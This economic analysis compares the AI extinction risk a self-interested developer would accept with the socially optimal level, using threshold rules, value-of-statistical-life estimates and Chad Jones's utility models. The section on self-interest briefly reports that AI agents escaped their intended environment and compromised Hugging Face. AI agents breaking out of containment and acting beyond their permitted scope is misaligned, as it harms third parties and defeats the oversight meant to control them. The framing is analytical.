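# How much extinction risk a self-interested AI developer would accept, compared with the social optimum

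## The question and the terms it needs

Some AI researchers believe that advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others consider this implausible because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out both positions and describes the risk as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extreme in severity. It also notes that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before releasing a system. To a large extent, then, the companies that build AI choose how much risk everyone runs. How much risk would a developer choose, and how does that compare with the amount that would be best for society?

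One reassuring answer is that developers will not build a system likely to kill everyone, because it would kill them too. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a version of this answer in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He thought that institutions developing AI would probably be careful, because extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else. A nuclear threat works because one side can hurt the other, he argued, whereas an AI catastrophe also hurts whoever caused it. Even if two countries believed that the first to build advanced AI would win everything, Shah expected the prospect of extinction to make them significantly less reckless. Fortune (2023) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying more bluntly that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it".

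If AI caused human extinction, the developer's own death would be one of about 8.2 billion. A developer who cares about that one death has a reason to be cautious, but the reason is only as strong as one person's wish to stay alive. People regularly accept small risks of death in exchange for money or convenience, and economists use these trades to estimate the "value of a statistical life".

Katja Grace states the general form of this objection in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Most of the costs of extinction fall on others, so a person who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is socially optimal. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, such as smoke from a factory.

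Grace's argument does not need a selfish person. In one of her examples, someone must either deploy the largest AI model to date or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. Humanity's future matters a great deal to them, though less than ten times as much as their career does, and abandoning the project would set that career back badly. If the career is worth 1 to them, the future of humanity is worth less than 10, and a 1% share of it is worth less than 0.1. Any blow that costs them more than a tenth of the career's value is enough to make them deploy. Her other example is humbler: a person picks a $100 AI lawyer over a $10,000 human one, while believing that such systems are gradually disempowering humanity, because their own contribution to the problem is so small. (Grace adds that the downside shrinks further if others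 would take the same risk anyway.)

This gives the direction of the difference between the developer's choice and the social optimum, but not its size. It also assumes that the gain is private. If the system would also cure strangers' diseases, those cures are an externality too, and a developer who ignores other people's deaths will also ignore their cures.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took the reassurance more seriously than most of its critics do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) observes that everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to make sure that nobody releases it. Carlsmith saw this as an important difference from climate change, where the harm to emitters themselves is generally small and delayed. But a single decision to deploy an AI system might add little to the total risk,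 and he thought some people would knowingly accept a non-trivial, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death. Many people have risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery. He wrote in a footnote that a known risk of death is therefore not especially conclusive evidence that nobody will do something, least of all if they think the risk is small and the upside great. History supports his view that some people will take such risks, but we can't infer from it how large a risk AI developers in particular would accept. A rule helps us work that out.

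### The threshold rule

Extinction risk here means the probability that going ahead with an AI project kills every living human. This is different from the ordinary risk that a particular person dies. *The Paradox of Doom*, a 2025 paper on extinction risk and impatience, distinguishes the two by timing, since people ordinarily die at different times and this keeps the species going. Someone who cares about more than themselves can partly insure against their own death by having children, but not against extinction. For a purely selfish person, however, dying alone and dying with everyone else are the same loss.

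A self-interested developer is someone who decides on an AI project and gives no weight to other people's welfare. To say what they would choose, we need a way to compare a gamble with a sure thing, and the standard one is expected utility. We give each outcome a number for how good it is for the developer (its utility), multiply each number by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. The developer picks the option with the highest total.

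Some notation:

- p is the probability that the project causes extinction.
- U0 is the developer's utility if they do not proceed.
- U1 is the developer's utility if they proceed and the project succeeds.
- Death has a utility of zero.

Going ahead gives the developer U1 with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. So they should go ahead if

(1 − p) × U1 > U0.

The two sides are equal at

p* = 1 − U0/U1,

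and this p* is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of extinction at which the decision-maker still prefers going ahead.

If U0 is 6 and U1 is 8, then p* is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. At a 20% risk, the expected utility of going ahead is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than 6. At a 30% risk it is 5.6, so the developer stops. The 8 is just a round number. The 6 comes from *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in which the economist Charles Jones studies when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He calibrates his model so that a year of life is worth six years of average consumption.

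The reassurance is right that a developer will not build a system they expect to kill them with near certainty, for any prize of ordinary size. But LeCun's remark divides systems into safe and unsafe ones, and the developer in the example does not. They refuse to build at a 30% risk and proceed at 20%, and both choices are sensible given their own preferences.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of U0 to U1, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Increasing U1 raises the threshold, but by less and less. With U0 still at 6, the threshold is 50% when U1 is 12 and 90% when U1 is 60, and it stays below 100% for any finite U1. A success that improves the developer's life by 1% justifies a risk of at most about 1%.

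Because extinction has a utility of zero, U0 and U1 in the rule above measure how much better each life is than being dead. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), an economic model of investors facing an AI takeoff, also gives extinction a utility of zero and describes this as conservative. A developer who valued life itself more highly would accept less risk for the same gain. If U0 and U1 were 16 and 18, for example, the prize would still be 2 units, but the threshold would fall to about 11%.

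The rule also treats "not proceeding" as a single outcome with a known value. In practice, a developer who does not proceed will still grow old and die, they might proceed later when the technology is safer, and a rival may build the system instead. Each of these changes U0 and therefore the threshold.

### Self-interest as an assumption

Pure self-interest is a modelling assumption and does not describe any actual developer. It is useful because it isolates how much a developer's fear of their own death would limit the extinction risk they accept if conscience played no part.

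Some AI developers voice concerns beyond their own survival. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had by then paused parts of its frontier-model development, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause is weak evidence about motives, since a selfish developer with a low enough risk threshold would also pause. But statements like Pachocki's are hard to read as concern only for the speaker's own life.

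*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the view that AI is very likely to kill everyone and asks why anyone would still build it. A cynical answer is that each engineer barely changes the odds and might as well get rich first. The supplement says this is partly true but overstated as an explanation for most people at the labs. It puts more weight on optimism, on a culture that has grown used to double-digit risks, and on people not quite believing what they say. One of its historical cases is Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when his experimental engine exploded.

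If that account is right, a threshold limits the risks a developer accepts knowingly but not the risks they take by mistake. For example, a developer who would accept at most a 5% risk will go ahead if they estimate the risk at 2%, even when it is really 20%.

### Private and social thresholds

Carlsmith distinguished the risks that a less than fully altruistic actor would accept from those that human society, let alone all future generations, would accept. The rest of this report depends on that distinction. The private threshold is the highest risk acceptable to a developer who counts only their own gains and their own death. The social threshold is the highest risk acceptable when everyone's gains and losses count. The simplest way to find it is to replace U0 and U1 with totals for everyone concerned.

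A small model shows how the two come apart. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a leader and a follower race to deploy advanced AI, and a catastrophe costs each of them D. Write I for the leader's investment and π for the probability that deployment goes well. When the winner takes everything, the leader needs a prize of at least

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

to make deployment worthwhile, while a planner who cares about both players needs

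(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

The planner's threshold differs from the leader's only in the factor of 2 on the catastrophe cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the investment is 10, the catastrophe cost is 90 and the chance of success is 90%. The leader then deploys if the prize is at least about 21, while the planner deploys only if it is at least about 31. So the leader deploys too early from society's point of view, even after counting their own ruin in full.

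With more than two people, we have to decide who belongs in the total, and people disagree about this. On the person-affecting view, we count only the interests of people who already exist or will exist anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopts this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In a note to the online version, he stresses that he set the impersonal perspective aside and that other important factors bear on which timeline is best all things considered.

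A broader measure of welfare counts future people as well as present ones. Extinction then also means losing all the lives that would have come later. If those lives would have gone well without the project, the social threshold for acceptable risk can be much lower.

Under a consent rule, a project needs the agreement of the people it endangers, however large the gains to others. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity*, AI development can be efficient, meaning that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle, yet sufficiently risk-averse households will veto it if they cannot buy a stake in the AI companies. Everyday attitudes to safety seem closer to a consent rule than to adding up gains and losses. Almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) remarks, although inside an AI lab the same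 figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Most people who have thought about the question expect a self-interested developer to accept more extinction risk than is socially optimal. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, for instance, concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. But it does not follow that a developer who ignores 8.2 billion deaths will accept a risk billions of times too high.

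That does not follow. As an illustration, suppose the earlier numbers hold, only present people count, and everyone alive starts at 6. If success would lift everyone to 8, the social threshold is 1 − 6/8, or 25%, the same as the developer's, because the developer ignores other people's gains in the same proportion as their deaths. If success would lift everyone else to 9, society would accept a 33% risk, and the developer would be more cautious than society. If success would benefit only the developer, the world would gain 2 units against 49 billion at stake, so the social threshold would drop to about 1 in 25 billion while the developer's stayed at 25%, some six billion times higher. The developer ignores the same number of deaths in all three cases, so that number alone cannot determine the size of the gap.

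## What value-of-life figures imply for a small risk

The threshold rule depends on utilities, which nobody can observe directly. Economists can observe how much money people want in exchange for small risks of death. If the risk is small enough, this is enough to calculate a threshold.

### How economists estimate the value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is the amount of money people would trade for a small change in their own risk of death, divided by the size of that change. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, the VSL is $900 divided by 1/10,000, or $9 million. This is also the total the group could raise to prevent the one death expected among them. The $9 million is based on what a 1-in-10,000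 risk is worth to each person, and is not a price anyone has put on their own life.

Much of the evidence comes from wages, because employers usually have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. Viscusi mentions that elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo received an extra $1,000 a year, because elephants are the greatest danger to zookeepers, and that firefighters who fought the fires in Kuwait received $500,000 a year. Usually the premium is small and not listed separately from the wage, so researchers compare jobs with different death rates and use statistics to separate the effect of the risk from everything else about the job and the worker. At a VSL of $9 million, a worker with a 1-in-25,000 yearly risk of dying on the job, about the US average when Viscusi wrote, earns an extra $360 a year for that risk.

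The alternative to using wages is to ask people how much they would pay to reduce a risk. In an example from the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, respondents would pay $50 on average to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which gives a VSL of $5 million. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) compare the two methods in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*. A survey can describe exactly the risk that a policy would change, but the answers are only useful if respondents understand the scenario. Wages reflect people's actual choices, but it is hard to find data good enough to isolate how much of a wage compensates for risk.

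Both methods give noisy estimates. *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, an OECD study of how the VSL varies with income, had to leave out 93 negative estimates, which taken literally would mean that people would pay to face more risk.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version that took effect in March 2026, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department still uses the method it adopted in 2013, so the increase reflects higher prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million, avoiding a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420.

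This is an average, and people differ a lot. According to Viscusi, workers in high-risk jobs have VSLs far below $9 million, while some in safer jobs have VSLs of $20 million or more. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019) cites a study of soldiers' re-enlistment decisions that implied a VSL of only $3 million to $4 million. Presumably people who mind danger less are more willing to take dangerous jobs. People who choose to build AI systems that they believe might kill them may also mind danger less, in which case $14.2 million would be too high for them.

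### The straight-line thresholds

If p is small, someone with a VSL of V regards an extra risk p of dying as equivalent to losing p × V dollars. A self-interested developer therefore goes ahead if their own gain is larger than p × V. The highest risk they will accept is

private threshold = own gain / own VSL.

For society, counting present people only, a probability p of extinction means p × N expected deaths, where N is the population. Society should go ahead if the total gain is larger than the cost of those deaths, so

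social threshold = total gain / (population × average VSL).

Both formulas are straight lines: if the gain doubles, so does the acceptable risk.

Suppose a founder would personally gain $1 million from a project worth $10 trillion to the world, and that everyone on Earth has a VSL of $14.2 million. The highest extinction risk the founder would accept is $1 million divided by $14.2 million, or 7.0%. For society, 8.2 billion people at $14.2 million each come to about $116 quadrillion, so the highest acceptable risk is $10 trillion divided by that total, which is 0.0086%, or roughly 1 in 11,600. The founder would therefore accept about 820 times as much risk as is worthwhile for the people now alive.

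A factor of 820 is far below 8.2 billion because the founder also ignores nearly all of the $10 trillion. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the general ratio:

private threshold / social threshold = s × N × (average VSL / developer's VSL),

where s is the developer's share of the total gain. The founder's share is 1 in 10 million, and a ten-millionth of 8.2 billion is 820. The size of the project cancels out. If the project were worth ten times as much and the founder's gain were also ten times larger, both thresholds would rise tenfold and the ratio would stay at 820.

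If everyone has the same VSL, the ratio is 1 when the gain is split equally, at about $1,220 each, and 8.2 billion when the founder keeps all of it. An engineer on a fixed salary who expects to gain only $500, as a consumer, would accept a risk of 0.0035%, which is less than half the social optimum.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, based on data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that most of the benefit went to consumers. At that share, the $10 trillion project would give $220 billion to the innovators and the rest to everyone else. If one person collected the entire $220 billion, their ratio would be about 180 million.

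Founders, investors and employees divide that money, often across several companies. Someone with 1% of it would gain $2.2 billion and have a ratio of 1.8 million. The founder in the first example gets about 1/220,000 of it, a stake more like that of a junior employee with some stock. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over half a century of very different innovations, and a company with a long lead in AI might keep more than 2.2%. If the project's total value is fixed, a larger share for the developer raises the private threshold but doesn't change the social one.

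### Incomes and the world average

Giving everyone an American VSL simplifies the calculation but poorly describes what most people would pay. In Burundi, where income per person was $260 in 2015, $1,420 is more than five years' income. Robinson and colleagues point out that an average person in a low-income country could hardly spend that much on such a small reduction in risk, given their other needs.

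To adjust for this, economists use the income elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The usual formula is

VSL in country c = US VSL × (income in c / US income)^elasticity.

With an elasticity of 1, the VSL is proportional to income. With a lower elasticity, it rises more slowly than income does.

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) used 953 wage-based estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 68 studies and found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. Using an elasticity of 1 and a US VSL of $9.6 million, it calculated VSLs for 189 countries, from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used survey evidence and reported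 an elasticity of about 0.55 for more affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

The newer OECD analysis covers 276 studies in 49 countries. Most of its main models give an elasticity between 1.0 and 1.1. The estimates run from 1.16 to 2.14 for low- and middle-income countries alone, and from −0.6 to 1.5 for rich countries. The rich-country range is too wide to tell us much, although it suggests a lower elasticity. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises using 1, and checking the result with 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for the others. The choice matters most for very poor and very rich countries. Tanzania's VSL is about $240,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with 1.5, while Luxembourg's is $19.2 million with 1 and $12.1 million with 0.5.

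This uncertainty matters here because a successful AI founder is likely to be far richer than the average person in Luxembourg. Suppose a founder has 100 times the average American income. Their VSL would be $1.42 billion with an elasticity of 1, and about $180 million with an elasticity of 0.55. A gain of $1 million would then justify a risk of 0.07% or 0.56%, compared with 7.0% for someone with an average VSL. I would put little weight on either of the founder's figures, since very few of the workers and survey respondents used to estimate these elasticities can have had such incomes. But the direction seems right, because a founder who is already rich would lose a more comfortable life by dying and so would need a larger gain to accept the same risk.

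The OECD puts the average VSL at $2.7 million for the world and $8.5 million for the United States, both in 2022 dollars. Pega, Momen and colleagues estimate a world average of 3.76 million international dollars for 2024 in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. An international dollar buys as much as a US dollar does in the United States. The table shows how these figures change the $10 trillion example if the founder's own VSL stays at $14.2 million.

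| Average VSL for the world | Social threshold (present people only) | Private threshold / social threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million (US figure for everyone) | 0.0086% | 820 |
| $4.5 million (US figure, scaled by the OECD's ratio of world to US) | 0.027% | 260 |
| $3.76 million (Pega and colleagues) | 0.032% | 220 |
| $2.7 million (OECD) | 0.045% | 160 |

The last row exaggerates the adjustment somewhat, because the OECD's VSL for the United States is also lower than the Department of Transportation's. The second row avoids this by using only the OECD's ratio of world VSL to US VSL. Either way, adjusting for income raises the social threshold three- to fivefold. This is small compared with the effect of the developer's share, which can change the ratio between the developer's threshold and the social one by a factor of millions.

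Whether society should adjust the VSL for income is a moral question as well as an empirical one. On the OECD's figures, a death in Tanzania counts for about 1/35 of a death in the United States, but US agencies use one VSL for rich and poor Americans. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, argues that a uniform figure can help or harm poor people, depending on who pays and who benefits. In one of his examples, poor consumers would pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, but a safety rule based on the population's average willingness to pay makes them pay $100.

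Similarly, if the AI project gives everyone $1,220, a Tanzanian with a VSL of $240,000 would accept a 0.5% risk of death in return, about 60 times as much as an American with a VSL of $14.2 million. A planner who used the American figure for everyone would turn down gambles that the Tanzanian wants to take. But if the $10 trillion goes to shareholders in rich countries, a planner who used the income-adjusted figure could count their gains as outweighing the deaths of people who receive nothing. An average VSL implies the same acceptable risk however the money is distributed. This isn't a problem if each person's gain is proportional to their VSL, since everyone would then accept the same risk.

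### Where the straight line breaks

Suppose the founder with a VSL of $14.2 million stands to gain $1 billion instead of $1 million. The formula now gives a private threshold of about 7,000%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. The formula gives an impossible threshold for any gain above $14.2 million, so it is useless for anyone with a sizeable stake in a leading AI company.

Martin and Pindyck explain why. The VSL is a local measure: it describes small trades around a person's present wealth and present risk. They write it as

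VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) / ((1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w)).

Here w is wealth, p is the risk of death the person already faces, and u and v are their utility if they live and if they die. The terms u′ and v′ are the extra utility from one more dollar in each case. The top of the fraction is what the person loses by dying, and the bottom is what an extra dollar is worth to them on average. A billion dollars changes w a lot, and a large risk changes p, so the person would no longer trade money for risk at the original rate.

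The v in this formula can stand for the value of leaving money to others, which is zero for a purely self-interested developer. Robinson and colleagues note that people's willingness to pay reflects a choice between spending money while alive and bequeathing it. For people who care about their bequests, a VSL based on ordinary deaths may therefore understate the loss from extinction.

With v at zero and no existing risk, the VSL is u/u′. The exact threshold, p* = 1 − U0/U1, equals (U1 − U0)/U1. For a small gain g, the numerator is about g × u′ and the denominator is about u, so p* is about g/VSL. The straight line g/VSL is therefore tangent to the exact threshold at a gain of zero. As the gain grows, the line keeps rising, but the exact threshold curves below it and stays under 100%.

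Part of the bend comes from the fact that dead people can't spend money. To isolate this effect, suppose that every extra dollar is worth as much to the founder as the last one. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if (1 − p)(VSL + g) is at least as large as the VSL, so the founder needs a gain of at least

g = VSL × p / (1 − p).

| Risk of death | Straight-line price | Smallest gain the founder would accept |
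|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | $1,420 |
| 7% | $0.99 million | $1.07 million |
| 50% | $7.1 million | $14.2 million |
| 90% | $12.8 million | $128 million |
| 99% | $14.1 million | $1.4 billion |

On the same assumption, the founder would pay $7.1 million to remove a 50% risk of death, half of what they would demand to accept one. Most people could not pay that much. Martin and Pindyck put an average American's lifetime consumption at roughly $1.6 million, and multiplying a VSL of $14.2 million by the risk gives a higher price than that once the risk is above about 11%. People cannot pay more than they have to remove a risk, but there is no upper limit on the compensation they can demand for accepting one. For very small risks the two prices should be the same, and Viscusi reports that labour market data support this.

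Martin and Pindyck also expect people to pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. An average person could not pay that as a lump sum, since typical VSL estimates are about seven times lifetime consumption. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the price per unit of risk, which rises with the risk a person already faces. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. Someone who will probably die has little reason to save their money. Chang, Stevens and colleagues apply the same idea in reverse in *The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality*, where each further unit of risk reduction is worth less as the total reduction grows.

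A developer is accepting a risk in return for a gain, so the straight line overstates their threshold. Correcting for this lowers the threshold only slightly in the $1 million example, from 7.0% to 6.6%. But even 6.6% is more than 1,600 times the yearly risk of death in an average American job, and far outside the range that wage studies cover.

The social threshold of 1 in 11,600 is better supported, because workers do face risks of about that size, and an average gain of $1,220 is small beside an American income. Even so, Martin and Pindyck warn that the VSLs of a country's population can easily add up to more than the present value of its projected GDP over the next 40 years. The $116 quadrillion in the example is roughly a thousand years of current world output, so humanity could not pay it to avoid certain extinction. The figure is more sensible as a rate for small risks, where it implies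 that avoiding a 1-in-11,600 risk is worth $10 trillion, or about a tenth of one year's output.

The founder with $1 billion at stake can spend the money only if they survive. Accounting for this lowers the threshold from 7,000% to 98.6%. That is a possible probability, but the calculation still assumes that the last million dollars would improve the founder's life as much as the first. If extra money adds less to people's lives as they get richer, the threshold is lower, and for a gain this large it could be much lower.

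## How much extinction risk a larger fortune can justify

Extra money is worth less to people the more they have, which lowers the 98.6% threshold of the founder with $1 billion at stake. Calculating how much lower requires a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into a measure of how good it is for a person. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the working-paper version of Jones's 2024 article, uses a function with one adjustable number for how fast extra consumption loses its value. The results are very sensitive to that number.

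### Utility with and without a ceiling

Jones writes the utility of a year with consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

or as u(c) = ū + log c if γ is exactly 1. An average American has c = 1, which is about $40,000 a year, and someone with c = 100 consumes $4 million a year. The number γ (gamma) is the curvature. If a person's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more dollar falls to a half when γ is 1, to a quarter when γ is 2, and to an eighth when γ is 3.

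The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. Death has a utility of zero, so without ū the formula would make every life worse than death when γ is above 1. Jones chooses ū to match what people pay for safety. He starts from a VSL of around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. In symbols,

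v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = 6 when c = 1,

where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result in years of that person's own consumption. This makes ū equal to 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3.

| Consumption (US average = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
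|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.49995 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 2, the formula is 7 − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches 7 but can't exceed it. Economists call such a function bounded. An average American already has six-sevenths of the utility that infinite consumption could give them. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, although at γ = 1 it rises very slowly.

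The founder in our example has $1 billion at stake. A VSL of $14.2 million is six times a lifetime consumption of about $2.4 million, so the billion would multiply their consumption by roughly 420. If γ is zero, every dollar is worth the same and the threshold is 98.6%, as before. The threshold falls to 50% if γ is 1 and to 14.26% if γ is 2. When γ is 2, no fortune, however large, would justify a risk above one in seven (14.29%).

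### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, society can switch AI on and later switch it off. While the AI runs, consumption grows at rate g, and the AI has a probability δ per year of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that society chooses T at the outset and faces all the risk immediately, and that if it survives, consumption stays at the higher level forever.

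One more year of use raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility. It also adds a probability δ of losing u(c). Another year is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so society should stop when

v(c*) = g / δ.

That is, it should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. With 10% growth (g) and a 1% yearly risk (δ), it should run the AI while the value of a year of life rises from its starting level of 6 years of consumption to 10.

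How long v(c) takes to reach 10 depends on the curvature, γ. When γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the total probability of extinction over those years is 33%. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should then switch the AI off after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

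If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on under any of the three curvatures. The break-even point is a yearly risk of 1.67%, a sixth of the growth rate. Jones says he made up his values for the yearly risk only to illustrate the tradeoff. Still, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% lowers the chance of extinction that someone with log utility (γ = 1) should accept from one in three to zero.

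People who can stop at any time do best to stop at the 33% risk, but they would accept more if they had to take or leave the whole 55-fold increase. That increase would raise their utility from 6 to 10, so they would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%. When they can choose when to stop, they stop at 33% because the added risk of continuing would outweigh the gain from further growth.

The stopping rule doesn't depend on the population, N, because the expected loss and the gain from another year of AI are both N times one person's. It doesn't depend on the weight on the future either, because the higher consumption and the loss of life would both last forever. A self-interested developer who shared in the growth like everyone else would therefore run the AI for exactly as long as a planner who counted everyone, including future people.

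Jones's assumption that nothing grows without AI makes stopping the AI look worse than it is. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024) adds 2% yearly growth whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years it runs. With a curvature just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In some cases with higher curvature, the planner no longer switches the AI on at all. The added growth matters much less if AI growth is very fast, since it is then a poor substitute.

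Ordinary growth weakens the case for running the AI in two ways. The AI adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction destroys a future in which people would have become richer anyway. For log utility and a discount rate of 4%, these changes lower the value of life at which society should stop running the AI from 10 years of consumption to 7.5. Consumption reaches the stopping point after growing by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 55, which now takes 15 years. With a discount rate of 2%, that point comes after only 10 years.

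### A single decision, and infinite consumption

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt the AI permanently, and all of the extinction risk comes at the start. If people survive, their consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2% or, in the case Jones calls a singularity, becomes infinite immediately. In a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones called the choice "the Oppenheimer Question", asking whether you would develop the technology and what risk of killing everyone you would take.

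| Curvature (γ) | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | Highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These thresholds assume that AI does not lengthen anyone's life. They are social thresholds that include future people, but in this model births matter only because they lower the rate at which society discounts the future. A planner who counted only present people and discounted their future at 1% a year would choose the same thresholds. So would a selfish person who had that discount rate, faced a 1% chance of dying each year, and expected an average share of the growth.

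It may seem odd that infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk when γ is 2, since the utility function by itself allows up to 14.3%. The difference comes from ordinary growth. Jones's formula for the singularity case is

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × 6) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × g0 / r),

where g0 is the growth rate without AI and r is the discount rate plus the hazard of dying, with births subtracted. Both are 2% in his calibration. The first fraction is the ceiling of one in seven. The second is a half, because growth at 2% a year would eventually deliver much of the same gain at no risk. When γ is 3, the first fraction is 1/13 and the second is 1/3, which gives 2.6%.

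In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones said that 10% yearly growth "would be just as good as a singularity". This is roughly right if γ is 2 or 3, since the highest extinction risk worth taking differs by only a couple of percentage points between the two. But it is clearly wrong if γ is close to 1, because the chance of infinite consumption then almost triples the risk worth taking.

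The sharp change around γ = 1 also appears when the risk is spread over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies an extinction hazard that rises as the economy grows and then levels off. Its social planner tolerates very little risk if γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, but tolerates much more if γ is 1 or less. In that case, the amount of risk tolerated depends strongly on the growth rate.

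When γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in Jones's model. He finds this unappealing, and sees it as consistent with economists' usual preference for values above 1. But it is a weak reason to reject log utility (γ = 1) for finite gains. For a millionfold increase in consumption, a person with log utility would accept a 70% risk of death, which is very high but far from certain.

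A LessWrong commenter, in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, made the opposite complaint, that if we assume people care little about enormously wonderful futures, we will of course conclude that they shouldn't risk much to reach them. The commenter is right that a bounded utility function largely determines the answer. The answer may still be correct, but the case for a low threshold is only as strong as the evidence for a high γ.

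The thresholds also depend on the assumed growth rate, and Jones chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. His more recent work stresses "weak links", the essential tasks that hold back production when everything else improves. For example, Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an infinite amount of software today would make people only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. On the utility function above, a one-off gain of 2% would justify an extinction risk of only about 0.33%, almost regardless of the curvature.

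### When the developer gains more than everyone else

In Jones's model everyone gains in the same proportion, but a successful AI founder would probably gain much more than other people. Suppose that a developer and everyone else start at average US consumption, and that success multiplies the developer's consumption by 100 and doubles everyone else's. The gains come immediately, nobody lives longer, and consumption would otherwise stay constant. We count only people alive today and ignore the developer's own tiny contribution to the social total.

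When γ is 1, the developer's utility rises from 6 to 10.61, so the private threshold is 43%. Everyone else's rises from 6 to 6.69, so the social threshold is 10.4%. The developer would therefore accept about four times as much risk as is best for society. When γ is 2, the thresholds are 14.2% and 7.7%. The developer's increase in consumption is still 99 times as large as anyone else's, but the thresholds differ by less than a factor of two because the first doubling of consumption provides just over half of the developer's utility gain.

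The gap is small because success is assumed to double the public's consumption. If success benefited only the developer, the social threshold with γ at 2 would fall to about 1 in 50 billion, while the developer's would stay at 14.2%. The curvature limits how much risk a huge private fortune can justify, but it doesn't keep the developer's threshold close to the social one when nobody else benefits.

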